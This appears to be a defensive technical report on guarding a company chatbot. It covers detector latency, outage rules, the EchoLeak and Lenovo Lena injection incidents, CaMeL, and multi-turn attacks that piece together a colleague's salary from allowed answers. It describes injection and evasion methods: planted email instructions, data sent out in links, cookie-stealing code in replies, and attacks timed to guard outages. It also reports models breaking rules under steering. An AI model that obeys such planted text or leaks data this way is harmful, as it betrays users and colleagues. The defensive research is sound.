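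A check on the *draft answer* can catch a policy violation however it came about, even one that began with a reasonable question, but it cannot undo the ticket. It also needs the employee's question, as the pay rule requires. In one small test, Oblakov and colleagues ran their guard on replies without the messages that had prompted them, and it flagged 40 of 71 safe replies, including 22 of 40 refusals. Those replies were in-character responses to jailbreak attempts, and the researchers suspect that the unusual style confused the guard. The missing messages probably contributed too.

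### Before the model, alongside it or during the answer

The simplest arrangement is to wait for each check to finish before going on. This is necessary when a check is meant to keep an API key from reaching the provider. When a check is meant to catch a jailbreak, the software can send the message to the check and the model at the same time, and hold the model's output until the check finishes. This doesn't delay the employee as long as the check is faster than the model, but the company sometimes pays for output it throws away. The software must not run any tool call until the check has finished.

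Another way to save time is a cascade, in which a fast check handles the clear cases and passes doubtful ones to a slower check. SafeGPT starts with patterns that take less than a millisecond, then looks for names and other sensitive terms in context, then compares the message with a map of the company's internal knowledge. On the 60 prompts with personal data, removing the patterns cut recall from 70.0% to 15.0%, while removing either of the slower steps changed nothing. On a small set of business scenarios, the full system and patterns alone both caught 68.2% of the unsafe prompts, but the full system flagged 78.6% of the safe ones, compared with 50.0% for patterns alone. Desai and colleagues call this a deliberate preference for over-blocking. An operator with the same results could drop the slower steps for that kind of traffic and still catch as many unsafe prompts.

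Checking the draft answer is harder when the assistant streams it, showing words on the screen as the model writes them. The safest choice is to hold back the whole answer until the check is complete, but if the model takes six seconds to write it, the employee looks at an empty screen for all that time.

The software can instead release the answer a sentence at a time. Before each release, the check should read the whole answer so far, because "She earns £41,000" breaks the pay rule only if an earlier sentence named Helen Marsh. Sometimes the salary comes before the identifying detail. "The highest salary in accounts is £46,000" might pass, and a later sentence might then identify the only person who could earn it. The check can still withhold the later sentence, but the user will already have seen the figure.

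Streaming an answer immediately and deleting it if a check raises an alarm is acceptable for a history essay that the company doesn't want to be responsible for, but a user can read a salary before it's deleted. A sensible compromise is to stream ordinary answers, but hold the complete answer until it has been checked whenever the assistant has opened an HR file during the session.

### A latency budget for one turn

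Two published sets of measurements indicate roughly how long a check takes. Both come from the people who built the system they measured.

| Milliseconds per check | Median | 95th percentile | 99th percentile |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, main run | 14.3 | 28.8 | 37.6 |
| HiveTraceGuard-Pro, second run | 32.8 | 48.8 | 76.0 |
| Gate AI | 53 | 571 | 612 |

One in twenty requests takes longer than the 95th percentile response time, so an employee who sends twenty messages a day would wait that long about once a day. She will probably remember that delay more than the faster responses.

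HiveTraceGuard-Pro has a 95th percentile of about twice its median. The messages in the test varied in length, which accounts for at least some of the spread. Gate AI's figures are much further apart because it is a cascade. About 90% of requests stop at the first stage, and the other 10% go on to a second. The 95th percentile falls in the middle of that slow group, so 571 ms is a typical time for a doubtful message. The reported mean of 104 ms fits this explanation:

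0.9 × 53 + 0.1 × 571 ≈ 105 ms

HiveTraceGuard-Pro's median latency more than doubled between the two runs, although the model weights were identical. For the second run, Oblakov and colleagues turned off an optimisation in the serving software and capped the software's share of the graphics card's memory. A smaller guard is also not always faster. In their main run, a guard with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 ms, while one with 0.6 billion took 37.2 ms. HiveTraceGuard-Pro writes only one token as its verdict, whereas a guard that also explains its verdict has to write many.

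Neither paper's timings include time spent waiting in a queue. Oblakov and colleagues sent one request at a time, and Goehausen and Sousa assumed that servers were already running and that there were no sudden bursts of traffic. Both systems would presumably be slower when many employees open the assistant at once, such as on a Monday morning.

Suppose the company wants the first sentence of an answer on the screen within 3 seconds, and the employee asks only about the hotel limit. The model takes 900 ms to write a search request, the search takes 300 ms, and the model needs another 900 ms to write its first sentence. These invented times total 2,100 ms, which leaves 900 ms for checking the message, the search request, the retrieved text and the first sentence.

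Four HiveTraceGuard-Pro checks in a row would fit easily. Even at the 99th percentile of the slower run, they would take about 304 ms. With four Gate AI checks, the result depends on how many go to the second stage. If each has a 10% chance of doing so, independently of the others, the turns divide like this:

| Checks that go to the second stage | Share of turns | Total checking time |
| --- | --- | --- |
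| None | 65.6% | about 210 ms |
| One | 29.2% | about 730 ms |
| Two or more | 5.2% | about 1,250 ms or longer |

So if one check in ten needs a second stage, about one turn in three includes such a check, and one turn in twenty exceeds the budget. The checks in a turn are probably not independent, since a strange question tends to lead to strange search results. That would make both turns with several slow checks and turns with none more common.

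The company can recover most of this time without a faster detector. The message check can run alongside the first model call, which takes longer, and ordinary code can check the search request almost instantly. The employee then waits for only two checks, and both need the second stage in only 1% of turns. Checking documents in advance avoids a common delay. If a search returns ten passages and the software checks them all at once during the turn, it has to wait for the slowest, and there is a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) that at least one needs the second stage.

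### When a check does not answer

Servers crash and networks stall, so the software needs a time limit for each check and a rule for what to do when the limit passes. It can fail open, letting the text through unchecked, or fail closed, withholding it.

A company can estimate the effects of failing closed and failing open. If employees send 6,000 messages in an eight-hour day, a ten-minute guard outage affects about 125 of them. Failing closed leaves those messages unanswered, while failing open lets them through unchecked. If one message in a thousand is an attack, the chance that at least one attack gets through unchecked is roughly one in eight. This estimate assumes that attacks arrive at random, but an attacker who can tell that the guard is down, or can overload it, will send his message during the outage.

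A time limit can itself cause failures when the check is a cascade. For Gate AI, a limit of 300 ms is well above the median of 53 ms, yet it would cut off nearly every request that reached the second stage. Failing open would then let through the very messages that the first stage was unsure about, while failing closed would block about one message in ten. The limit would have to be above 700 ms, since the slowest request that Goehausen and Sousa observed took 699 ms.

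Very long messages need their own limit. In one exploratory probe, HiveTraceGuard-Pro labelled a harmful request safe when it was embedded in an extremely long text. Oblakov and colleagues advise operators to cap input length, but to keep intact the guard's instructions and the message being judged when they shorten the conversation.

The company can set a different rule for each check. A check for off-purpose requests can fail open, because the worst outcome is that the assistant writes an essay unrelated to work. A check on a tool call that opens a ticket should fail closed, because the employee can try again a minute later. As a middle option, the software can limit what the assistant does while a check is down. The assistant might stop reading email and HR files but keep answering questions about the travel policy, so an employee asking about hotels would not notice the outage.

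### Limits that hold when every detector misses

No detector catches every attack when an attacker keeps trying, so the company should consider what happens after one gets through. Some of the consequences depend only on ordinary software.

One limit is to run every search with the employee's own access rights instead of a single account that can read everything, even though one index for the whole company is easy to build. The software should send the employee's identity with every search and drop the passages she may not open before the model receives them. Removing them from the answer afterwards is much weaker, since the model already has them and may paraphrase them.

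Another limit is a short list of tools. The assistant needs to open helpdesk tickets, so it should have a tool for that and not one that sends any message to any address. The software can also change the list during a session. If it withdraws the ticket tool while the assistant summarises an employee's email, an instruction planted in the email can't make the assistant open a ticket. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, a paper by researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft that Willison (2025) recommends, takes this approach further. Its designs prevent an agent from solving arbitrary tasks, giving up some usefulness for security.

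Each tool should also accept only certain types of value. The ticket tool might accept a queue from a fixed list, an employee number and a cost of up to £500. If the model enters a supplier's email address in the employee number field, the call fails, whatever caused the error. The free-text description remains the weak point because it can contain any text, including a salary list.

The software can ask the employee to confirm actions that are hard to reverse. Ordinary code should write the confirmation summary by copying the actual recipient and text, because a model that has just followed a planted instruction may also write a misleading summary. Somebody who approves fifteen actions a day will stop reading the summaries, so the company should require confirmation only for the few actions where a mistake matters.

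### EchoLeak and a way out for data

Access rights don't help when the data already belongs to the user. In January 2025, Aim Labs researchers reported a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant for office software. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft 365 Copilot*, a single email could make Copilot give away any data in its context, meaning anything it was working with at the time, without relying on any specific user behaviour. Microsoft finished its fix in May, and the researchers published their findings on 11 June.

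CyberInsider's *EchoLeak Exploit Enables Silent Data Theft from Microsoft 365 Copilot* reports that the attack got past existing guardrails. Willison (2025) attributes the damage to one system combining access to private data, exposure to text from an attacker, and a way to send data out. The attack sent the stolen data out in a web address that led to the attacker's server.

An assistant that reads email needs the first two to do its job, but the third should have been limited. If the software removes links and images that point outside an approved list of sites, the model may still follow the planted instruction, but the data can't get out. The assistant could work with a very short list, perhaps the company's intranet and the booking site.

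OpenAI offers a version of this limit in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode, which it launched for enterprise, education and healthcare plans on 13 February 2026 and extended to personal accounts in June. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), the mode lets ChatGPT browse only stored copies of web pages, so no live request leaves OpenAI's network. It also turns off or restricts file downloads, images in answers, live connections to other services and Agent Mode, in which ChatGPT carries out tasks for the user. Administrators can allow particular apps and particular actions within each app.

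Willison approves of the mode because its restrictions are fixed and no language model decides when to apply them, so an attacker can't get around them by manipulating a model. He also infers that ChatGPT's default settings do not reliably protect data against a determined attacker. OpenAI says that most users don't need the mode.

Lockdown Mode does not stop prompt injection itself. A stored web page can contain a planted instruction just as a live one can, and that instruction may still cause the model to give a false answer. If an administrator allows an email app and leaves its "send" action on, a planted instruction could also cause the model to send data out by email.

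### Lena and answers that contain code

Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, had a different weakness. In August 2025, researchers at Cybernews showed that a single message could make Lena produce an answer containing code that a web browser then ran. The code could steal session cookies, small files that show a website that a user has already logged in. Fisher (2025), in *Lenovo's Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information*, reports that the cookies belonged to support staff, and that an attacker could use one to enter the support system without a password and read live chats.

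OODA Loop's *Critical flaw plagues Lenovo AI chatbot* attributes the flaw to weak cleaning of inputs and outputs. Lenovo has since fixed it, according to the OECD's *Lenovo AI Chatbot Vulnerability Exposes Users to Cyberattacks* (2025).

For decades, web developers have addressed this problem by converting any code in a stranger's text into characters that a browser shows but does not run. Lenovo's software apparently treated Lena's answers as the company's own text, although a stranger's message had shaped them. The same conversion should apply wherever the output of the company's assistant appears, including the tickets that helpdesk staff open in their browsers.

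### CaMeL: planning without reading the data

The limits described so far reduce the damage a misled model can do. CaMeL, a design Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2025, tries to keep planted text away from the model that makes the decisions. It builds on Willison's earlier proposal to use two models, one with access to tools and one without.

Suppose an employee asks the assistant to open a helpdesk ticket summarising a supplier's latest email. The planning model reads only her request and writes a short program: fetch the email, have the second model summarise it, and open a ticket with the summary. The second model reads the email but has no tools. If the email contains an instruction to look up salaries, the second model may respond by writing something odd in the summary, but it can't search for anything, and the program contains no salary search.

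A strange summary can still do harm if it goes to the wrong place, so CaMeL also labels data. According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the software that runs the program labels every value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, the software applies the operator's policies, which are written as ordinary code. One policy might allow text from an HR file to go only into tickets that HR alone can open.

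Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, tested the separation without any such policies. They adapted AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted instructions, so that several CaMeL agents worked together. They tested five models on 949 attacked tasks each. On average, 12.9% of the attacks succeeded without CaMeL and 0.2% with it, but results varied widely by model. The attack success rate for GPT-4.1 fell from 36.1% to 0.5%, while GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL. The researchers warn that stronger, adaptive attacks might still have worked on GPT-5.5.

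Every attack that got past CaMeL did so where one agent passed work to another. An agent might paste a web page it had handled without reading into its request to a second agent, whose planning model would then treat the planted text as an instruction. Peters-Gill and colleagues closed this gap by sending data separately from instructions, and no attack succeeded after that. The company would face the same problem if it split its assistant into an email agent and a helpdesk agent.

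CaMeL also makes agents less useful. On a separate test of 112 multi-step professional tasks, with no attacks, it reduced the share of tasks agents completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. The planning model has to write its program before reading any data, so it can't change the plan when a document contains something unexpected. It also needed a written description of the format of each tool's output.

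*SecureClaw* (2026) reports a greater loss of usefulness. In its adapted run of CaMeL on AgentDojo, none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks, while the paper's own competing system completed 59. Some of the difference may come from the adaptation, and the comparison was made by a competitor.

The policies matter more in another set of tests. In reruns of CaMeL described in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), 138 of 141 attacks in one category succeeded against the model MiMo-v2.5 when the policies were off. With the policies on, CaMeL blocked every attack, but its usefulness collapsed. Peters-Gill and colleagues also ran CaMeL without policies, but almost no attacks succeeded, so the results seem to depend heavily on which attacks a test contains.

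One task in those reruns was for the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. With the policies off, CaMeL's planning model wrote a program that carried out whatever instructions the file contained, and the attack succeeded. Separating instructions from data can't help with a task like this, because the user has asked the assistant to treat the data as instructions.

Employees rarely need that from an HR and travel assistant. Most of their questions follow the same plan: search the policies, then answer. A programmer could write that plan once, without a planning model. The company could then keep the stricter separation for email, which outsiders can write, and accept that the assistant won't act on a supplier's request until the employee has read it and asked for the action.

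## How a compliant session turns into a violation

An employee can sometimes work out a colleague's pay from a chatbot's answers without opening any restricted file. Access rights and checks on individual messages don't prevent this, because the pay rule allows each answer he needs.

### Eight allowed questions

Suppose an employee has the session below with the company's assistant. The pay scale is invented. The last column shows what he could work out about Helen Marsh's salary from the answers so far.

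| Turn | Question | Answer | Helen Marsh's salary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What does grade 6 pay? | £38,000 to £46,000 | Unknown |
| 2 | How do people move up within a grade? | By £1,000 every April, until they reach the top | Unknown |
| 3 | Where does somebody start after a promotion? | At the bottom of the new grade | Unknown |
| 4 | Can a manager agree a different salary? | Not below grade 8 | Unknown |
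| 5 | Who works in accounts, and what do they do? | Twelve names and job titles, including Helen Marsh, credit controller | Unknown |
| 6 | What grade is the credit controller's job? | Grade 6 | £38,000 to £46,000 |
| 7 | When did she get promoted to it? | May 2023 | Probably £41,000 |
| 8 | Have the April rises gone ahead every year since? | Yes, all three | £41,000 |

After turn 8 he only has to add three rises to the bottom of the grade: £38,000 + 3 × £1,000 = £41,000.

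The pay rule covers only replies that link a person to pay. Turn 1 contains a pay range but no person. Turn 6 identifies a person, since only one employee is the credit controller, but it contains no amount. A reviewer who saw each turn separately would find no violation.

A reviewer who read from the beginning would first object at turn 6. By then the employee knows both Helen Marsh's grade and its pay range, and the rule's examples treat giving both in one reply as a violation. The assistant should have withheld the grade. Stopping at turn 7, the first question about Helen herself, would still protect her exact pay but not the range.

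If the pay scale, the grade of every job and the promotion notices are all on the intranet, the employee can do the same calculation without the assistant, so a guardrail only slows him down. The company might do better to stop publishing promotion dates. A guardrail is more useful when the assistant combines facts that few employees would find or think to connect.

### Conversational Risk Accumulation

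Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this kind of failure Conversational Risk Accumulation (CRA). Their definition uses two scores. The score g(tᵢ) comes from turn i alone. The score G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) also takes the earlier turns into account. A session shows CRA if all three of these conditions hold:

- the session as a whole breaks the policy;
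- the highest single-turn score stays below the turn threshold: max g(tᵢ) < τ;
- for some G, the highest score with history reaches the session threshold: max G(tᵢ | t₁ … tᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ.

In the pay session, the highest score for any single turn might be 0.3, for the question about Helen's promotion, which is below the turn threshold of 0.5. When scoring includes the earlier turns, the score might jump to 0.7 at turn 6, above the session threshold of 0.6.

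Whether a session counts as CRA depends on the single-turn detector as well as the conversation. If a better detector scored turn 7 at 0.6, it would flag that turn, and the same eight turns would no longer fit the definition. The third condition is also easy to satisfy, because a G that gives every session a high score meets it. The condition is only meaningful if G must also give harmless sessions low scores.

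Mishra and colleagues distinguish five ways risk accumulates. The pay session is an example of *aggregation leakage*, in which harmless disclosures add up to a sensitive one.

In a *fragmentation attack*, the user splits a prohibited request into acceptable parts. Suppose the assistant is not allowed to draft employment contracts. A manager asks it for a sentence about working hours, then one about holiday, then one about notice periods, and pastes them into a contract. A guardrail that checks each reply separately passes all three because none of them is a contract on its own.

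*Behavioral conditioning* gradually weakens the assistant's refusals. For example, an employee asks whether the company will approve his promotion, which the assistant is not allowed to predict. He then asks how people with his record usually do, and then what the assistant would guess if it had to. The assistant commits itself a little further with each reply.

Mishra and colleagues use *intent drift* to mean a gradual change from a harmless goal to a prohibited one. A user might ask about hotels in Lyon, then restaurants, then day trips, and finally request an itinerary for a family holiday unrelated to work.

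In *context poisoning*, false or hostile text early in the session affects later answers. If an employee pastes in a memo that gives the hotel limit as £200, the assistant may keep using that figure even though the limit in the travel policy is £160. Context poisoning is defined as deliberate, but an outdated memo would have the same effect.

These categories can overlap, and Mishra and colleagues describe them as a starting point. Nobody has yet tested whether different people would sort the same sessions the same way. The first version of their benchmark covers fragmentation, conditioning and aggregation, so there is less evidence for intent drift and context poisoning.

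### Steering and wandering

The employee in the pay session may have wanted Helen's salary from the start. Or he may have heard that she is retiring and wondered whether to apply for her job. Someone considering a promotion would naturally ask about grades, rises and starting pay, and might ask how long the current credit controller has been in the post. Either way, the transcript would be identical and the assistant should withhold the grade.

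Users who wander into a restricted topic usually accept a refusal or ask HR, while users who are deliberately steering the session tend to try another wording. Researchers have studied deliberate steering since at least 2024, when gradual-escalation attacks such as Crescendo appeared.

The assistant can also drift while the user's goal stays the same. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (2026) describes a user who told GPT-5.4 at turn 9 never to recommend a product costing more than 50 dollars. At turn 17, it recommended headphones at 349 dollars. Breaking a rule's numerical limit many turns after it was set accounted for 63% of the failures on logical rules, and the pattern appeared in five of the seven models tested.

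### Drift without an attacker

Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) found in *Drift No More?* that models did not get steadily worse as conversations lengthened. They compared each model's next-token predictions with those of GPT-4.1, which served as the reference for a model that keeps to the goal. They measured drift at turn t, written Dₜ, as the KL divergence between the two sets of predictions. It is zero when both models give every possible token the same probability, and it grows as the probabilities move further apart.

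They described its course with a simple equation:

Dₜ₊₁ = Dₜ + g(Dₜ) + ηₜ − δₜ

Here g is the model's systematic tendency to drift further or return, η is random variation, and δ is the effect of a reminder. If g lowers drift when it is high and raises it when it is low, drift settles around a fixed level.

In one experiment, models had to keep rewriting a passage as three formal bullet points while the user requested a chattier tone and personal anecdotes. In the other, the tested models played customers rather than the assistant in simulated conversations with an airline and a shop, so the results apply only indirectly to a company chatbot. In both experiments, drift fluctuated around a different level for each model rather than continuing to grow.

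To estimate that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the change in drift between turns. For Llama 3.1 70B without reminders, the slope was −1.05 and the line explained 49% of the variation. They interpreted the negative slope as a force pulling the model back towards its goal. But independent random values around a fixed average would give a slope of −1, and the line would explain 50% of the variation. The fit supports their finding that drift didn't build up, but it is poor evidence that anything corrected the drift.

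In the airline and shop conversations, Dongre and colleagues also tried restating the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This cut the average divergence by 6 to 12% across three models. A judge model's scores, on a scale of 1 to 5, rose by 16 to 27%, from 2.7–2.9 to 3.3–3.4. But reminders did not always help. For Llama 3.1 70B, the estimated level in the fitted equation rose slightly, from 14.8 to 15.7.

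A constant level may still be too high. In *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, Kruthof (2026) gave seven models research briefs, each with five to eight firm constraints, and asked for a proposal. In some runs, the user then wrote only "Continue" at each turn. In others, the user asked for more novelty, a stronger design or an extra component, as a colleague might.

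The two models that Kruthof followed turn by turn showed no sudden change when the user wrote "Continue". When the user asked for improvements instead, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite stretched or broke at least one constraint in 42.1% of runs at turn 1, 78.9% at turn 2 and 86.8% at turn 5. Its drift levelled off only after most proposals had departed from the brief. GPT-5.4's rate never exceeded 21.1%.

When asked separately, the models could still restate the constraints with about 97% accuracy, and some of the errors came from replies cut off by a length limit. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, GPT-5.4 could restate the brief but did not fully keep to it in 7.9% of pressured runs, compared with 25.0% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 75.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the shares were 42.1%, 80.3% and 98.7%. In most of the cases Opus counted, the model had stretched a constraint rather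 than plainly broken it. Human raters, who saw a smaller sample, found an outright violation in 7.7% of first-try proposals and 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Kruthof also had the models go over the brief again after turns 2 and 4. The share of runs that departed from it fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama 3.3 70B, and did not change for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The company can easily add the pay rule to every message it sends the model, which will help with some models. It still needs to check the answers, since a model that recites the rule correctly may break it in the same session.

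Mild pushback from a user is less likely to cause a violation. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026), agents that had followed a workplace rule kept to it 80 to 100% of the time when an employee asked them to double-check, and many that had broken it corrected themselves. The GLM model instead abandoned compliant answers and stuck to violations.

### PBSuite: company rules under pressure

*PLURALISTICBEHAVIORSUITE*, or PBSuite (Varshney, Sreedhar and colleagues, 2025), tested whether chatbots follow company rules in harmless conversation and under deliberate steering. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 policies for chatbots in 30 industries. One policy, for example, bars an online school's assistant from editing students' essays. PBSuite kept 1,100 prohibitions that a judge could check from the conversation alone. GPT-4.1 also rated each reply from 1 (complies) to 5 (clearly violates), and the figures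 below count only ratings of 5.

In the single-turn test, the user asked outright for something prohibited. In the next test, the user asked two to four permitted questions on a related topic before making the prohibited request. In the adaptive test, a planning model devised up to five strategies for each rule, and an attacking model carried out each one over up to seven turns, adjusting to the replies. A rule counted as broken if any strategy worked.

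| Model | Single turn | After harmless turns | Adaptive pressure | Ceiling for 35 direct requests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.2% | 0.1% | 25.1% | 7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.3% | 0.3% | 37.6% | 10% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 38.0% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.9% | 7.9% | 76.8% | 75% |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.0% | 0.3% | 74.4% | 30% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.8% | 1.7% | 84.4% | 47% |

The last column is a calculation for comparison, not a result from the paper.

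Putting the policy in the system prompt reduced clear violations on single requests from 9.6–19.0% of replies to 0.2–3.9% across the models. Harmless turns before the request made little difference. The violation rate rose only for Llama 3.1 8B and stayed the same or fell for the other five models. A long, ordinary conversation therefore poses little danger in itself, at least when the prohibited request at the end is explicit.

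The rates rose to between 25.1% and 84.4% under adaptive pressure. Role play, storytelling and requests for mock documents were among the most effective approaches against GPT-4o.

### How much of the rise comes from extra attempts

The single-turn rate is an average over individual replies, while the adaptive rate gives the attacker up to five conversations of seven turns, or 35 messages, to break each rule once. Some of the rise would occur even if the attacker learned nothing from the replies. If p is the single-turn rate, 35 independent direct requests would succeed at least once with probability

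1 − (1 − p)³⁵

If each request has a 0.2% chance of making GPT-4o break a rule, the chance of at least one violation in 35 independent requests is 1 − 0.998³⁵, or about 7%. Repetition could achieve at most this at that average rate, because some rules are easier to break than others and repeated requests would keep breaking the same ones.

For GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and both Qwen models, the adaptive rate is well above what the number of attempts alone could produce, so the steering must have contributed. For the two Llama models, the number of attempts could explain almost all of the rise. A test with 35 direct requests per rule would settle this, but PBSuite doesn't include one.

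If 25.1% of GPT-4o's rules were broken by at least one of the five strategies, the average strategy broke between 5.0% of the rules (if no two strategies broke the same rule) and 25.1% (if all five broke the same ones). The lower bound is 25 times the single-turn rate, and neither bound assumes that attempts are independent.

Studies of general jailbreaks also suggest that both factors matter. *MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave five multi-turn attacks the same number of turns and retries, and some lost much of their advantage. But *MultiBreak* (2026) allowed only one attempt of each kind, and multi-turn attacks still succeeded more often than single prompts.

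A rise in successful attacks over multiple turns can also come almost entirely from one technique. In *APort Vault* (2026), a test of agents that make payments, attacks using forged receipts caused 1 unauthorised transfer in 2,184 single-turn attempts and 112 in 2,183 multi-turn attempts. Results for the other attack categories hardly changed. A company that tests its assistant should therefore record results for each technique as well as an overall rate.

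The PBSuite judge adds further uncertainty. Two people labelled 26 of GPT-4o's replies to adaptive attacks, half of which the judge had called violations. Their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.51, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Because the judge had split the sample evenly, this means they agreed with it on about three in four replies. They agreed with each other more often, with a kappa of 0.73. Varshney and colleagues mention two kinds of judge error, both of which inflate the violation rate. The judge counted as violations conversations that had little to do with the rule and replies that gave only generic or fictional information. A sample of 26 is too small to correct the results for these errors.

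Most violations in PBSuite came by the fourth turn. Agents that talk to each other also leak information early. In *Loose Lips* (2026), the leakage rate peaked in the first turn or two, although six turns revealed up to three times as much distinct information as one. *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel* (2026) found that 62% of first-time disclosures occurred in the first three turns. Requests to confirm a guess had a disclosure rate of 25.9%, compared with 0.9 to 2.7% for other kinds of turn. The pay rule already prohibits confirming a guess, and the high disclosure rate is a good reason to test that clause separately. The pay session leaks much later because its first five answers reveal nothing about Helen by themselves.

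### Newer models

The models in PBSuite date from 2024 and 2025. Tests of 2026 models use a similar setting, but each leaves out an important part.

*Beyond Single-Policy* (Liu, Hu et al., 2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on company policies created by PBSuite's method, but only with single messages. Five models made errors in 2.4 to 4.2% of cases when one rule applied, and in 15.9 to 49.3% when one reply had to satisfy several rules. These errors include withholding something the policy allowed, so they are not directly comparable with PBSuite's violations. Of 1,000 labelled cases from real chatbots, 47.6% involved more than one policy. A session that moves from pay bands to job titles to promotion dates also involves several rules, even if each message seems to concern only one.

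*ADVERSA* (2026) applied pressure over many turns to Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, but it tested for general harms, not violations of company rules. Four of its 15 conversations produced a jailbreak, three of them in the first round. Only GPT-5.2 refused at first and then complied when the attacker reframed the request. Fifteen conversations are too few to compare the models, and the attacking model refused to write some of the messages meant for Gemini.

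Single-turn tests only partly predict which models will follow the rules throughout a conversation. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), which tested general standards of conduct, 15 models ranked similarly on opening messages and on whole conversations, with a rank correlation of 0.73 (1 would mean the same order). But *MultiTurnPSB* (2026) describes two models for medical questions whose results were statistically indistinguishable on single messages and differed 19-fold when the same attacker persisted over several messages. The company can use single-turn results to narrow its choice of model. It should then test complete sessions against its own pay rule, including some in which no single question breaks the rule.

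## Tracking a user's intent across a session

A check can stop the pay session at turn 6 only if it connects a job's grade with a pay scale that the assistant gave five turns earlier. A session tracker is a detector that uses information from earlier turns to score the current one. It can reread the whole transcript, reread only the last few turns, compute a few signals after each turn, or keep a learned summary that it updates as the conversation goes on.

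### Rereading the transcript

The simplest tracker sends the whole transcript and the pay rule to a judge model every time the employee writes. At turn 6, the judge's input contains both the pay range for grade 6 and the fact that the credit controller is on that grade. If HR changes the rule, the company can edit a paragraph of text without retraining anything.

The amount of reading grows faster than the conversation. If each turn adds L tokens, then over n turns the judge reads

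L × (1 + 2 + … + n) = L × n(n + 1) / 2

A conversation of twenty 300-token turns contains 6,000 tokens, but a judge that rereads the conversation at every turn reads 63,000 in total. This is still cheap. Mishra and colleagues put the price of having GPT-4o-mini read an eight-turn session at about $0.0003, so running such a check on all 6,000 of the company's daily messages would cost around $2 a day. They still rule out the judge for live use, partly because it takes one to three seconds and sends the conversation to an outside company. The delay is a problem for an assistant that should start answering within three seconds. The privacy objection is weaker here, since an outside provider already runs the assistant's main model.

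The amount of conversation a model reads may also affect how accurately it detects attacks. In *DeepContext*, Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had four language models look for attacks in either whole conversations or only the last five turns of each. With the shorter text, F1 rose from 0.42 to 0.51 for Llama Guard 4, from 0.58 to 0.65 for GPT-5 nano and from 0.65 to 0.67 for IBM's Granite Guardian, and stayed at 0.51 for Qwen3Guard. The researchers think that harmless early turns dilute the signs of an attack. F1 alone doesn't show whether the longer text caused more misses or more false alarms.

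A sliding window of five turns also limits token use, to 27,000 tokens over the same twenty turns, but it leaves out earlier turns. At turn 6 of the pay session, the window covers turns 2 to 6, so it omits the pay scale that the assistant gave in turn 1. The judge would receive a job title and a grade with no amounts, and would probably allow the answer. A user who suspects a window can also ask harmless questions until the incriminating turn drops out of it.

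### Three signals after every turn

Mishra and colleagues reduce each turn to three numbers, one for each of three ways a session can go wrong.

*Drift* measures how far the conversation has moved from the session's opening intent. The software compares the embedding of the opening intent with the embedding of a summary of the current state. Their cosine similarity is 1 when the embeddings point in the same direction and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The signal rescales this to run from 0 to 1:

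drift = (1 − similarity) / 2

*Disclosure* measures how much the assistant has revealed about each person, organisation or place. The operator lists the attributes that matter for each kind of entity and gives each attribute a weight: 0.05 if it is public, 0.10 if internal, 0.20 if confidential and 0.35 if restricted. For entity k, let wₖ be the total weight of the attributes revealed so far, aₖ the share of its attributes revealed, and mₖ the total weight of all its attributes. Then

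disclosure = Σ (wₖ × aₖ²) / Σ mₖ

Because of the square, the first fact about a person adds little and the last adds a lot, which fits how a profile becomes identifying as it nears completion.

*Falling refusals* measures whether the assistant is giving in. Let r be 1 for a reply that refuses or hedges and 0 for a reply that complies. The software fits a straight line through the last six values of r and takes its slope, b. The signal is

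falling refusals = 1 / (1 + exp(κ × b))

where κ is a positive number that sets how strongly the signal reacts. A flat line gives 0.5, and a declining one gives more.

The paper defines r first as 1 for compliance and then as 1 for refusal, and only the second definition gives the right sign. Suppose an employee asks whether he will be promoted, and the assistant refuses twice and then answers twice. With 1 for refusal, the values are 1, 1, 0, 0 and the slope is −0.4. If κ is 5, the signal is 0.88. If 1 instead means compliance, the slope is +0.4 and the signal is 0.12, so the tracker would score the weakening refusals as low risk.

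Refusals are also hard to recognise. The reference software looks for typical phrases, a method that can easily misclassify "I can't find your booking" as a refusal.

The total score is a weighted sum:

total = 0.35 × drift + 0.45 × disclosure + 0.20 × falling refusals

The suggested warning level for the total is 0.45. Disclosure also has a warning level of its own, 0.20.

### The pay session, scored

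Suppose the company tracks four attributes of each employee: job title (weight 0.10), promotion date (0.10), grade (0.20) and salary (0.35). Counting only Helen Marsh, the disclosure signal develops like this:

| Turn | New fact about Helen Marsh | Disclosure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 4 | None | 0 |
| 5 | Job title | 0.01 |
| 6 | Grade | 0.10 |
| 7 | Promotion date | 0.30 |
| 8 | None stated | 0.30 |

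At turn 7 the assistant has revealed three of the four attributes. Their weights add up to 0.40, and all four weights add up to 0.75, so

disclosure = 0.40 × (3/4)² / 0.75 = 0.30

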